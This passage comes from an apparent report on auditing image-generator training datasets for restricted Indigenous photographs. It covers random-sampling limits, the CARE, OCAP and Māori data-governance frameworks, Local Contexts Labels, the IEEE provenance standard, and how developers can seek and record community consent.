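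Both methods miss any picture the auditor doesn't already know about. They also require someone to process the restricted photograph, so whoever holds it should compute the numbers or fingerprint on their own machine and share only the result. Uploading it to a public search site would create another copy.

Public search sites used to make this kind of checking much easier. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* describes a woman who searched LAION-5B and found a photograph of her face a doctor had taken for her medical file in 2013, although she had signed a form limiting its use to that file. Willison's tool closed in December 2023, and Hong and colleagues report that LAION's search site is no longer accessible, although anyone can run its code on their own computer. Few communities have the staff and equipment to do that for billions of images.

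Some dataset makers use a model to describe what each picture shows. The audit in *MONET* (2026) uses a model to label the people and cultures in an image, and to return "unknown" when the evidence is weak. The model is instructed to look for clothing, buildings and signs. A close-up of a sacred object against a museum's grey backdrop contains none of these, and a portrait contains no visible clue that the person in it has recently died.

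Auditors need to test any such detector on ordinary web images before relying on it. Lee and colleagues tested a detector for watermarks, the marks that stock libraries print across their previews. It scored 97 out of 100 on a standard test set but only 47 on images from CommonPool, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

### What a random sample can rule out

A search can show that a dataset contains restricted images, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that there are none. A random sample can put an upper limit on their share. If a share p of the dataset is restricted, the chance that n images drawn at random include no restricted ones is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, so an auditor who finds none can use that value as an upper limit on p with 95% confidence.

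If an auditor checks 10,000 random images and finds no restricted ones, the rate in the whole dataset could still be nearly 0.03% at 95% confidence. In LAION-5B, that would be about 1.75 million images. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, the largest of which is the size of the sample that Hong and colleagues downloaded.

| Random images checked, with no hits | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Equivalent in LAION-5B | Viewing time at one second each |
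|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17.5 million | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.75 million | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 175,000 | 3.5 working days |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 17,500 | 35 working days |
| 12.8 million | 0.00002% | 1,400 | 444 working days |

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise every restricted image they see, and they won't. If they recognise half, the upper limit doubles, so a dataset could still contain up to about 3.5 million restricted images after reviewers find none in a sample of 10,000. One second is also far too short to judge an unfamiliar object, so real viewing times would be much longer.

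Finding only a few restricted images in a sample gives an imprecise estimate of how many the dataset contains. Three in a sample of 10,000 suggest a rate of 0.03%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.09%, or roughly 360,000 to 5.1 million images in LAION-5B.

Dead links cause a subtler error by hiding some images from the auditor. Hong and colleagues could not download 21.4% of their CommonPool sample, although the dataset's makers had downloaded every image in that sample two years earlier. An auditor can draw other images to replace the missing ones, but the audit then covers only images that are still online. It will miss a photograph that a museum has taken down at a community's request, even though earlier downloads of the dataset may include it.

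Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling where restricted images are most likely to be. Suppose that 2 million links in a dataset lead to museum websites. If an auditor checked a random sample of 10,000 of them and found no restricted images, they could infer that the whole group probably contains no more than about 600. That result wouldn't apply to the billions of links elsewhere, so the auditor would still need a smaller general sample.

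Hong and colleagues combined sampling with searching to find CVs. They took a random 0.1% of CommonPool, searched the text inside its images for keywords, and found 3,770 matches, of which they could still download 3,634. They discarded illegible documents and obvious fakes, which left 805, and found a real person online for 168 of those. From this they estimated that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs. The true number must be higher, because the search missed some. The same method would suit restricted photographs, with the search for online profiles replaced by a final check by people from the communities concerned.

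### Review by communities

Software cannot settle whether a picture is restricted, so people who know the rules should do the final review in an audit. Most of a random sample would be shopping pictures and advertisements, so audit staff can save the reviewers time by sorting the images first and passing on the likely cases. For each one, a reviewer could read the source, the date and a short neutral description before deciding whether to look at the picture. A restriction may apply to the staff too, so they should sort from captions and web addresses as far as possible.

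This step misses images restricted by peoples who were not invited to review the dataset. A reviewer may also decline to say that a photograph shows something secret, because saying so would reveal part of the secret. An auditor should therefore accept a request to leave out an image without requiring a reason.

Spawning lets anyone flag a picture in its collection, for any reason. The picture disappears from public view at once, and reviewers then restore or replace it. Hiding a picture before reviewing it suits restricted images well, but the system still depends on someone from the community knowing that the dataset exists and finding the picture in it. A public explanation beside a flag could also attract the attention that the community wants to avoid.

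### What outsiders can learn about closed datasets

The methods described so far require access to the dataset, or at least to its list of links. Human Rights Watch could do its study only because LAION had published that list, and the group points out that companies' private datasets remain unexamined. LAION made much the same point in its own defence. LAION has received most of the criticism because its dataset is open, while less is known about companies that may have collected the same pictures.

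Outsiders have some indirect evidence of what a dataset contains. A museum's server logs record which files bots requested and which bots requested them, though some bots disguise themselves. The museum can also look up its own addresses in Common Crawl's published index of saved pages. These sources can show that someone collected a page or file, but not that a developer kept the picture after filtering or trained on it.

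Developers have also disclosed some of their sources. Birhane and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, partly on YFCC100M, a dataset of pictures from Flickr. Hong and colleagues list Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen among the image generators trained on parts of LAION-5B. If an auditor finds a restricted photograph in an open dataset, there is a fair chance that it was used to train any given model built on that dataset, though the developer may have taken only a subset. European law now requires summaries of training data, but these list the most heavily scraped websites and rarely identify individual pictures.

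A model's output is weaker evidence of what its training data contains. Arts Law's *The problem with AI generated images* describes AI-made pictures of Aboriginal people and art on the stock site Adobe Stock, and notes that Adobe had not explained how its models are trained. Murdoch University reports concern that the software had learned from real Indigenous artworks without the artists' consent. It may have, but a model can also learn to make crude imitations from other imitations, and people may have used another company's model to make the pictures they uploaded to the site. A near-exact copy of a known photograph would be much stronger evidence that the photograph was in the training data.

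The most useful check would be for the developer to search its own training data. A community or museum could supply digital fingerprints of particular photographs, and the developer could report which ones match files in the data, without either side showing the other a picture. The community would have to trust the developer's report unless an independent auditor could watch the search.

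## Establishing who has authority over an image and recording it

Once an audit finds photographs that may be restricted, the dataset maker needs to know who has the authority to decide about each one. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) cites a United Nations estimate of more than 370 million Indigenous people in over 90 countries, with more than 5,000 distinct cultures. No directory lists who may speak for each of these cultures about images.

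*Extending the CARE Principles from tribal research policies to benefit sharing* explains that advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that a people's authority over its data does not depend on where the data are. On this view, the source community still has authority over a photograph stored on a server in another country. Several frameworks base duties for whoever holds the data on this claim.

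### The CARE Principles as instructions

Indigenous and allied researchers drafted the CARE Principles at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. The alliance, an international network, released them in 2019. Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data to include information about a people's stories, belongings and cultural sites, even when outsiders produced it. A tourist's photograph of a ceremony is therefore Indigenous data. The drafters had research, government and museum data in mind, so applying the principles to scraped images takes some interpretation.

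Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should be able to gain from the data. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* lists a sub-principle under which institutions must actively support communities in using and reusing the data. The maker of an image collection would at least have to let a community search for its own pictures, obtain good copies and correct the captions. A community can't use a list of five billion links without a search tool. Access to the finished model is a weak substitute, since everyone else gets that too.

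Authority to control is the most demanding principle for a dataset maker. It means that Indigenous peoples set the rules for their data and take part in decisions about data that others hold. In practice, the dataset maker would need to identify, for each community, a body that can keep a picture out by refusing it. An advisory panel that the company can overrule would not be enough. The principle also covers how a people is named and represented, so a community could replace "Moqui" with "Hopi" in a caption even if it had no objection to the picture.

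The principle of responsibility requires those who work with the data to show how its use supports the community. The text reproduced in *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) calls for "meaningful and openly available evidence". A developer could publish whom it consulted, what those people decided and which models it trained on the pictures, leaving out anything the community wants kept private. Carroll and colleagues also include investment in the community's own skills and systems, so a developer would need to do more than ask once for permission.

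Under the fourth principle, ethics, Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing are the main concern throughout the life of the data, and Indigenous peoples judge its harms, benefits and future uses. Reuse can cause serious disputes, as when the Havasupai Tribe sued Arizona State University after researchers used members' blood samples, given for diabetes research, in other studies. Under this principle, permission to show a photograph in an online catalogue does not extend to training an image generator on it. *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data* proposes that holders disclose in advance whether data will be made available for future use, by whom, and where the data will be.

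Carroll and colleagues expect data holders to meet all four principles together, so a company that paid for community projects but kept the final say would fall short. There is still no agreed way to check compliance. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) reported that no process existed for assessing whether a research project met the principles, and said that one could be ready by 2022. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) lists a model for such assessments among efforts still under way. A developer's statement that its dataset complies with CARE therefore means little unless the communities concerned confirm it.

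### FAIR, OCAP and Māori data governance

CARE is a companion to the FAIR principles of 2016, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR helps a program locate a file, read its terms and combine it with other data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that FAIR encourages sharing while ignoring power differences and the history of how the data was collected.

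FAIR does not require data to be open. A museum could publish a clear record of a photograph, with instructions for requesting access, but let only members of the community see the picture. This satisfies both FAIR and CARE for many images, but it fails for the most secret ones, where even a written description can break a rule. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that a researcher can usually assess FAIR alone, whereas assessing CARE requires conversations with people.

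First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the 1990s, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre holds the trademark. Possession, meaning physical control of the data, goes further than CARE. To satisfy it, a dataset maker would leave the image files on a server run by the First Nation or by an organisation it trusts, and outsiders would apply to use them there. A dataset that anyone can download cannot meet this condition. The Centre already gives access to unpublished survey records through its own data centre. OCAP belongs specifically to First Nations. Métis and Inuit organisations have their own research principles, so a developer should not apply OCAP to every Indigenous photograph from Canada.

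Māori data governance treats data as a taonga, or treasure. Hill reports that Amber Craig sees data as having mauri (life force) and whakapapa (genealogy) as well as tapu, and wants it to remain in Māori hands. The Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga applied whakapapa to record-keeping in its 2018 principles. It asks that metadata, the information attached to data, show where the data came from, why and in what context someone collected it, and who was involved. The network also prefers that the data be stored in New Zealand.

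It helps to think of a digital photograph as having a genealogy, in which every crop, copy and recaptioned version descends from an earlier one. Anyone who wants to withdraw the original needs to know about those descendants. New Zealand's government uses a protocol based on Māori concepts, Ngā Tikanga Paihere, to guide researchers' access to the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a large research database. Some Māori organisations write similar obligations into data licences.

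### Labels, Notices and Mukurtu

Local Contexts, the organisation behind the TK Labels, separates the community's role from the institution's, and only a community can apply a Label. Anderson and colleagues count 30 Labels, including a related set for biological material. The Labels fall into three groups: provenance Labels identify the source community, protocol Labels state its rules for sharing, and permission Labels state which uses it allows. Each Label has a fixed icon, a title and an identifier, but the community can rewrite the text to match its own rules.

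Local Contexts' *Notices* explains that institutions and researchers use Notices rather than Labels, and that they cannot change the wording. One kind of Notice invites collaboration, another discloses that Indigenous rights may apply, and a third records how staff should care for an item. Local Contexts (2023) lists datasets and photography collections among what can carry a Notice, and a community may later replace a disclosure Notice with its own Label. A dataset maker could therefore add a Notice today, but this would not amount to permission to use the images. A company that added one to a scraped collection and then trained on it would still not have dealt with the problem it had acknowledged.

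Communities can use Labels where copyright gives them no rights. *Benefit sharing* points out that only a copyright holder can grant a Creative Commons licence, while Labels need neither copyright nor new legislation. However, a picture's licence and Label can conflict. For example, a photographer's licence may let anyone reuse a picture with credit, while the community's Label limits it to community use. A program that reads only the licence will treat that picture as free to use. Anderson and colleagues recommend discussion in such cases. That can work for a museum, but a program that collects millions of pictures needs a rule in advance. The safest rule is to follow the stricter of the two until someone with authority decides otherwise.

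Mukurtu, the software that grew out of the Warumungu archive, enforces a community's access rules directly, so a crawler without an account cannot open a restricted picture. The protection ends if a member downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues' 2021 paper describes systems like Mukurtu as consistent with CARE but generally not with FAIR, because their metadata needs enriching. If a community passes a photograph from Mukurtu to a museum, the museum's catalogue needs fields for the access rules, or the photograph will be stored without them.

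### IEEE 2890-2025, the provenance standard

In November 2025 the engineering association IEEE (2025) published IEEE 2890-2025, the first international standard on the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. It had authorised the project in June 2020. The standard applies to historical collections as well as new datasets, and the Indigenous Data Alliance's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* (2026) names artificial intelligence and machine learning among the industries it is meant for.

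The standard establishes a common set of parameters for provenance and a process for recording them. According to the abstract, IEEE intends it to cover:

- what the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data includes, and how to embed it digitally;
- when, where, how and in what format to disclose it;
- how to connect data to people and place, and identify it over the long term;
- how to make provenance fields work across different platforms and databases;
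- any limits on recognising provenance.

Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, says in the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025) that provenance should show where data came from, how it has moved and how it may have changed. For a photograph, that would mean recording the people and place shown, who took it and in what circumstances, everyone who has held it since, and every crop or new caption.

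A dataset maker also needs to record who can make decisions about the picture. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) proposes machine-readable fields for this in city data. They record whether a dataset contains data about Indigenous communities, who holds the rights, which community gave permission and what area the data comes from. The rights-holder field can name a non-Indigenous steward. Under CARE, naming only a museum there would not be enough, because the museum may have no authority to agree to AI training.

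The IEEE document is a "recommended practice", which means it sets out what users should do rather than what they must do to conform. Developers don't have to adopt it. Recording an image's provenance also doesn't establish consent. A company could perfectly document that an intruder took a photograph inside a kiva, and then train a model on it.

The working group's definition of "data actors" includes applications and systems as well as people. But Carroll says that "ultimately people are responsible", so a company could not blame its crawler for discarding a provenance record.

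### Where a label gets lost

A hypothetical case shows how a community's rules can be lost before an image reaches a model. In 1911 a visiting teacher photographs a woman carrying a basket to a winter ceremony, and the print ends up in a county archive. Its copyright has expired. The archive consults the woman's people, who agree to put the picture online for study. They add one Label with the instruction to view it only in winter and another ruling out commercial use.

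| Step | What moves on | What happens to the Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Archive record | The picture, title, date, the words "public domain" and a Local Contexts project number | Visible beside the picture and readable by programs |
| Copy to a national picture portal | The picture and the main catalogue fields | Lost if the portal keeps only one rights statement |
| Web crawl | The code of the archive's page | Lost if the page loads the Labels separately after it opens |
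| Pairing | The image address and the alt text "Woman with basket, 1911" | Lost, because the program ignores the rest of the page |
| Download | A smaller copy of the picture | Any rules written inside the file may disappear when the program saves it again |
| Training | The picture and its caption | Never reach the model, even if the dataset has a column for them |

This sequence is inferred from how dataset makers usually work, not drawn from a documented case. The loss is almost certain at the pairing step, which is also the easiest to fix. LAION-400M had a column for any Creative Commons licence that its makers' program detected, so a rights field can survive at that scale. Anderson and colleagues advise institutions to put the Local Contexts project number in the "Rights" field of a catalogue record. A dataset maker could copy that number and the page address into two extra columns.

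The number leads to the current text of the Labels on the Local Contexts Hub, the organisation's online system. Communities can change their rules, so the dataset maker's program should look the text up again before each release and each training run. Local Contexts' *Integration Partner Guide* (2025) covers updates and scheduled requests of this kind. A dated copy of the text is a sensible backup, because the Hub is run by a small non-profit and is moving to paid subscriptions, according to Local Contexts' *Collections Care Notices*.

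Preserving an image's Label is useful only if somebody acts on it before training. The program that selects training images has to read the Label column and, if the model is commercial, leave out images labeled for non-commercial use. The dataset maker should remove secret material from the public list altogether, because a public column marked "secret/sacred" would help people find it. An image without a Label may still be restricted, since the community may not know the image exists.

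### When authority is unclear

The records for many old photographs omit or misidentify the people shown. Museums can mark these records with the Attribution Incomplete Notice, which tells the public that attribution is missing or inaccurate, as DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels* explains. A dataset maker should likewise write "unknown" rather than record a model's guess based on clothing. A guess in the record looks like a fact and may lead people to consult the wrong community.

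If an unidentified picture falls under the museum-style default for ceremonies, remains and burial goods, it should stay out of the dataset while someone researches the photographer or the collection. An unidentified picture of a street market does not need the same caution. Carroll and colleagues (2021) warn that leaving out Indigenous data merely because it lacks identifiers erases the people concerned and biases the results.

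Several communities may have a claim to the same photograph, for example if it shows a gathering of neighbouring peoples or a ceremony that two nations inherited from common ancestors. *Indigenous peoples and local communities as partners in the sequencing* describes a Label for attributing data to multiple communities, each of which can register its own interest. The paper concerns genetic samples, but the method suits photographs equally well. Mukurtu also lets different communities attach their own accounts to the same item.

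These tools record a disagreement but don't resolve it. If two peoples share a ceremony and only one agrees to training, the dataset maker should leave the picture out, because one people's agreement cannot waive the other's rule and the dataset maker is in no position to rank their claims. The Ganalbingu owners in *Bulun Bulun* had a similar rule for mass production.

Governments do not recognise every Indigenous people. NAGPRA's consultation rules use federal recognition to decide which tribes qualify. But Carroll and colleagues maintain that Indigenous peoples keep the right to decide their own governance and membership, however states define them. A dataset maker that consulted only recognised tribes would repeat any mistakes in the government's list.

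Dataset makers need some protection against people who claim an authority they don't have. In 2023, the organisers of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *IEEE Provenance* consultation on the draft standard asked commenters for their affiliations to confirm that each was Indigenous or an authorised representative. Dataset makers should ask for less proof from a group that objects to the use of an image than from one that permits it, because wrongly leaving out an image is easier to correct than wrongly including one.

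A depicted person's family may also disagree with the community's representatives. The CARE literature offers little guidance on whose view should prevail. Its definition of Indigenous data covers both individuals and collectives, so both have a claim. It helps to ask what the restriction protects.

Suppose a tribal council approves a set of portraits for training, and a granddaughter asks the developer to leave out her late grandmother. The developer should leave the portrait out, because the council's approval does not replace the family's say over a relative's face. If the family wants a portrait included and the council objects, the decision depends on what the picture shows. A picnic snapshot may contain nothing for the council to protect. If the grandmother is taking part in a restricted ceremony, the council's refusal should stand, because the ceremony belongs to more people than her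 descendants. A mixed case, such as a portrait in ceremonial dress, should go back to the family and the council. The record should name both parties, so that a later user does not mistake one party's permission for everyone's.

### Whether voluntary rules change practice

These principles and Labels are not legally binding. Their supporters describe Labels as "extra-legal", and no court will fine a developer for ignoring one. There is better evidence that the principles and Labels have changed how institutions behave.

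The Library of Congress is the best-documented case. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy people from Maine on wax cylinders. The catalogue listed the songs under Fewkes's name and Harvard University as the rights holder. From 2015 the library worked with the Passamaquoddy Tribe and Local Contexts to correct this. Elders listened to the recordings and identified names and songs. They agreed to share more than 70% of the recordings for public education, on condition that the record named the Passamaquoddy and that nobody used the songs commercially. The library put the tribe's Labels in its catalogue and created a data field for Indigenous cultural authority, which it can now use for any collection.

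This account comes from Anderson and colleagues, who include a co-founder of Local Contexts and so have a stake in its success, but the change to the library's catalogue is public. The project covered 31 cylinders, and building the relationships took several years, while updating the technology was the fastest part. A dataset maker could copy the new field quickly, but filling it in properly for thousands of communities would take far longer.

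Other institutions have made smaller changes. The National Museum of the American Indian applied care Notices to 50,000 belongings that it cannot yet return. The Indianapolis Museum of Art at Newfields added Notices to its African, South Pacific and Native American collections online, as a step towards consulting communities. DataCite, which has registered more than 98 million identifiers for research data, published instructions for including Labels and Notices in its records. Anderson and colleagues say only that projects are "starting" to include them, which suggests that use is still low.

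Lilya (2026) reports in *Next on Native Bidaské* that new guidelines for academic publishers also recommend metadata that helps communities find work about them. Lydia Jennings of Dartmouth College, who helped lead that effort, asks why communities should share information "if it's not protected".

Members of the UN biodiversity treaty have decided that databases, tools and models that depend on digital genetic sequences should operate consistently with the CARE principles, according to *Indigenous microorganisms and benefit sharing*. That wording could cover some AI models, but it does not cover photographs.

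There is much less evidence about AI developers. *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting Indigenous knowledge in academic writing, mentions that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project prohibits unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it improperly. This shows that a community organisation asserted its authority against AI collectors, but not that the repositories complied. The museums and libraries that adopted Labels already had staff who dealt with communities, and their reputations depended on those relationships. A company that scrapes the web may have no such staff and no reputation that depends on communities.

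Voluntary rules can become binding when someone with power over a developer adopts them. A museum could share its high-resolution files only with developers who agree to keep the Labels, and a government could require the IEEE standard in contracts for AI systems. Tribes can also write CARE into their research codes and require outside researchers to accept those terms before a project begins. This gives a tribe leverage over new photographs taken on its land, but much less over old ones already online.

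## Asking for consent

Once a dataset maker knows who has authority over an image, it can ask them for permission to use the image. This is difficult because the dataset maker has to explain uses it may not have decided on yet, and the people who must answer often have few staff and many other requests.

### The steps in order

The developer should first approach the body with authority, through that body's own procedure if it has one. Haas and colleagues report, for example, that the Osage Nation has had a research protocol since 2016, under which researchers submit a proposal before they work with potentially sensitive Osage material. The first letter should describe the images in neutral words without attaching them, because the person who opens it may have no right to see them. It should also make clear that the community can decline to discuss the matter.

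The developer then tells the community in writing what it intends to do, before anyone there spends time on the pictures. Some of those deciding may prefer to hear this in person and in their own language, so the budget needs to cover travel and interpreters.

The community needs time and payment to do the review. Indiana University found that Native nations had booked consultations four to six months ahead after the NAGPRA rules changed in 2024, so a developer who first asks a month before launch has started too late. In January 2025, more than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers, practitioners, community members and allies met in Sydney to discuss AI. *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson et al., 2025) sets out the group's aims for 2035, which include fair compensation for cultural products, expertise and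 knowledge. The developer should pay the same fee whether the community consents or refuses, because a fee that depends on consent puts pressure on the people deciding.

If the community agrees, both sides record the conditions. Reconciliation Australia's *Respecting and Protecting ICIP* (2025) suggests contract clauses stating that Traditional Owners own their Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) and that others must respect it. These clauses are useful because Australian law does not yet recognise ICIP as a right in itself. But a contract normally binds only those who sign it, so it should require the company to impose the same terms on anyone who receives the images or the model.

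The last step is to agree on how consent will be reviewed and withdrawn. Barrowcliffe and colleagues want consent to lapse after a set period unless the community renews it, which makes the developer responsible for seeking renewal. Holtzman writes in *My Museum's Reluctant Undertakers* that tribal preservation officers change often, so the agreement should name an office to contact as well as a person. It should also settle in advance whether a model already in use may stay in use after consent lapses.

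### What to disclose

Barrowcliffe and colleagues call for consent to a purpose the developer has specified beforehand, covering the model, the system around it and its whole life cycle. "Improving our products" would not meet this requirement because nobody can tell what it rules out. For a vision model, the developer should specify at least the following.

| Subject | What the community needs to know |
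|---|---|
| Training or testing | Whether the images will train a model, test one or both, and whether the model classifies, describes or generates pictures |
| Viewers | Which staff, annotators and raters will see the images, and whether the company can honour limits based on gender or initiation |
| Outside services | Which other companies' servers or models will process the files |
| Release of the data | Whether anyone outside the company will get the files, the links or the captions |
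| Release of the weights | Whether the public can download the model, after which anyone can adapt it and nobody can recall it |
| Commercial use | Who will earn money from the model, and whether customers may sell what they make with it |
| Later models | Whether the images, or captions and pictures that the first model makes from them, will train its successors |
| Withdrawal | What will stop if the community changes its mind, and what will not: copies that others hold, released weights, and whatever a finished model has learned |

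Outside services are easy to overlook when asking for consent. For *IKTRACE*, researchers at Carleton University in Canada ran public documents about the Arctic through a hosted service that does not reveal its underlying model. That may matter little for published reports, but a community whose restricted photographs went through such a service would struggle to find out which model had processed them.

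Developers often won't know some of the answers. They should record what they don't know and treat any use they can't yet describe as one the community has not agreed to. Asking again for each new model is more work for both sides, but otherwise the community would be giving permission for uses that nobody has described.

### Why permission to display does not cover training

A community that lets a museum put a photograph online is approving one use by one institution. The museum can show the picture with an explanation beside it and can take the page down later. A training set normally omits the explanation, and the trained model may produce new pictures that the community never saw or approved.

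Communities already separate digitising from sharing. Creative Workplaces, an Australian government body, gives the hypothetical example of an arts organisation that stores recordings of Elders in a digital archive open only to community members and language learners. More generally, *CultureStrong Platforms* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026), a white paper for Wikimedia Australia, argues that knowledge keeps its connection to a people after it becomes publicly accessible, and that people should ask whether it belongs in the public domain at all. It also cites a United Nations Special Rapporteur's warning that open access to digitised heritage must not reduce source communities' control over it or help others exploit it commercially.

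A developer could argue that anyone who agrees to put a picture on the open web accepts that strangers will copy it. This is somewhat convincing when a community itself recently published the picture under a licence allowing any use, but hardly convincing for an agreement made in 2005, when nobody could have considered the risk of an image generator.

Consent from the person in the picture is similarly limited. The National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA) asks people for permission to use photographs of them or their children. Its *Photo, audio and video consent form* (2025) lists uses that include brochures, websites, television and social media, and tells people that they can withdraw their consent. If a photograph also shows a restricted ceremony, the person's agreement to appear in it does not replace permission from the people responsible for the ceremony.

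### Projects that have asked

No well-documented project appears to have obtained source communities' consent to train a vision model on restricted images. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype app from Curtin University that recognises wildflowers and plays their names in Noongar, an Aboriginal language of Western Australia. The article does not describe how the developers sought permission, and photographs of wildflowers raise few of the problems that photographs of a ceremony do.

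Projects on speech and text offer better examples of how to ask for consent. *IKTRACE*, which sorts Indigenous knowledge in academic writing, grew out of more than a decade of collaboration with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, an Inuit organisation. The partners obtained a research licence from the Nunavut Research Institute and ethics approval from the university. They held a workshop in Cambridge Bay in January 2024, then refined a list of nine subject areas in calls from March 2024 to December 2025. Outside experts who work closely with community members did the first round of checks on the program's results, but community members have not yet checked them. A developer without such a relationship would probably need longer.

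*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a plan that combines personal and collective safeguards. The University of Western Australia's ethics board and Google's privacy and legal teams reviewed the consent forms for the people making recordings. A team of Indigenous research assistants will screen the recordings and transcripts and erase culturally unsafe material before sharing anything. This includes stories about specific people and places, even though the speaker chose to tell them. The same arrangement would work for photographs, provided the screeners know the rules of the people shown.

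### Who decides, and what silence means

Developers can ask individuals or communities for consent, but they also need a rule for images when nobody has answered. They can include those images until someone objects (an opt-out rule) or leave them out until someone agrees (default exclusion).

Individual consent suits portraits and family pictures best, because the person shown has the most at stake. Shared ceremonies require community consent, which also gives a small group more bargaining power than its members would have separately. Community consent takes longer to get, though, and communities may disagree with each other. At Chicago's Field Museum, two tribes claim the same items, but only one wants access restricted. Holtzman points out that the NAGPRA rules give the museum no clear way to satisfy both.

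The case for an opt-out system is mostly practical. It puts little burden on developers, requires nothing from communities that don't mind, and keeps ordinary pictures of Indigenous life in the dataset. But people can opt out only if they know that someone has their pictures. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) lists the ability to find the data as one of its three requirements for Māori control of research data. It also reports that few policies uphold Indigenous rights to the data that universities collect about Māori. If such policies are scarce even at universities, which know what studies they have run, a family has little chance of finding its photographs in a scraped dataset.

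The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which publishes resources for a family of Indigenous North American languages, demanded the deletion of data that came from dictionaries. *IKTRACE* takes the case from a 2024 paper by Marie-Odile Junker, the project's editor. The case doesn't prove anything about images, but it suggests that a stated ban on data mining may not keep material from being collected, and that anyone who objects then has to find the copies and pursue whoever holds them. A dictionary project with an editor and a website is better placed to do that than most families or village councils.

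Excluding images by default protects communities that never hear about the dataset or have no time to reply. But it could also lead developers to exclude all Indigenous material without ever asking anyone. Barrowcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people distrust AI and oppose its use, but warn that staying out could widen the digital gap and leave communities without a say in tools that might help them.

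The rule should therefore depend on what the picture shows and where it came from. Excluding a picture by default makes sense if it shows the kind of material that museums now withhold until someone consents, or if it comes from a source known to hold restricted images. An opt-out is defensible for pictures of a street market or a football match, if the developer publishes a searchable index and acts on objections quickly.

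### What consultation costs communities

The best evidence of what happens when many institutions ask at once comes from tribal nations' experience under the 2024 NAGPRA rules. More than 300 institutions now have NAGPRA business that concerns the Osage Nation, and the number is rising. Some mailed the nation long collection reports and asked for comments within 30 days. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians heard from many museums that had never contacted it before. Staff from both nations gave these accounts, writing with Haas and colleagues.

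Chris Caseldine, a curator at Arizona State University quoted by Holtzman, estimates that tribal offices went from handling requests from perhaps ten institutions at a time to ninety. This is one curator's impression, but it fits what tribal nations report. Federal funding for a tribal historic preservation office covers one employee on average, and the office cannot spend this money on NAGPRA work.

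The Osage and Eastern Band offices still welcome the requests, because consultation leads to the return of ancestors and belongings. An AI developer usually has nothing comparable to offer. It is asking people to work on its product for free, so it has a stronger reason to pay them than a museum does.

In an invented example, a developer wants to use 4,000 images, 100 from each of 40 communities. A reviewer needs ten minutes per image to read the record, look at the picture if appropriate and write down a decision. Reviewing all the images takes about 670 hours. If each community also holds three two-hour meetings with four people present, the meetings add 960 hours. At $75 an hour, the developer would owe about $122,000 in total.

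This is a small sum for a large AI company, and the request means about 41 hours of work for each community, roughly one person's working week. But if ninety developers sent the same community a request of that size, they would create about 3,700 hours of work, more than two full-time employees could do in a year. Money would help the office hire staff, but it would not increase the number of elders with the knowledge to decide.

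Developers can reduce the work for communities by asking jointly and by letting a community decide about a whole collection at once. The Illinois State Museum and its Native partners wrote procedures for identifying and handling sensitive items. Haas and colleagues report that consultations involving several institutions have since used parts of these procedures as a starting point. A community could likewise publish one set of terms for AI training and change it when it chose. Developers should not share a community's answer with each other unless the community has agreed, since it may trust one company and not another.

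### When finding the right people requires research

The new rules require museums to get consent before they study an item, but some museums say they must study it to find out whose consent they need, which Holtzman calls a catch-22. Federal officials reply that the existing records are enough to decide which tribes to invite, and that museums can then ask those tribes for permission to study the item further.

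That answer works poorly where records are sparse. Holtzman also finds the official guidance unclear about how a permitted "visual inspection" differs from a physical one that requires consent. There is good reason for the caution, however. Trevor Reed, a Hopi law professor whom Holtzman interviewed, says researchers had used NAGPRA as a pretext for studying tribes further without their consent.

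Dataset makers face the same circular problem, because opening a photograph or running it through a model to identify the people in it may already break a rule. They can follow the officials' order, checking the written record first and then sending a neutral description to each community that seems likely. If that fails, they can leave the photograph out of the dataset, while a museum holding an ancestor's remains still has to find out where they belong.

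### Signs that consent has failed

A company may appear to have consent when it has only relied on a convenient spokesperson, such as an adviser on its payroll who approves images from a dozen peoples. The agreement should show who gave that person authority and for which images. Sometimes one community does act for another. Holtzman reports that a tribe without a preservation officer may let a better-resourced tribe take over a repatriation. A developer that receives an answer from one tribe on behalf of another should confirm it with the tribe being represented.

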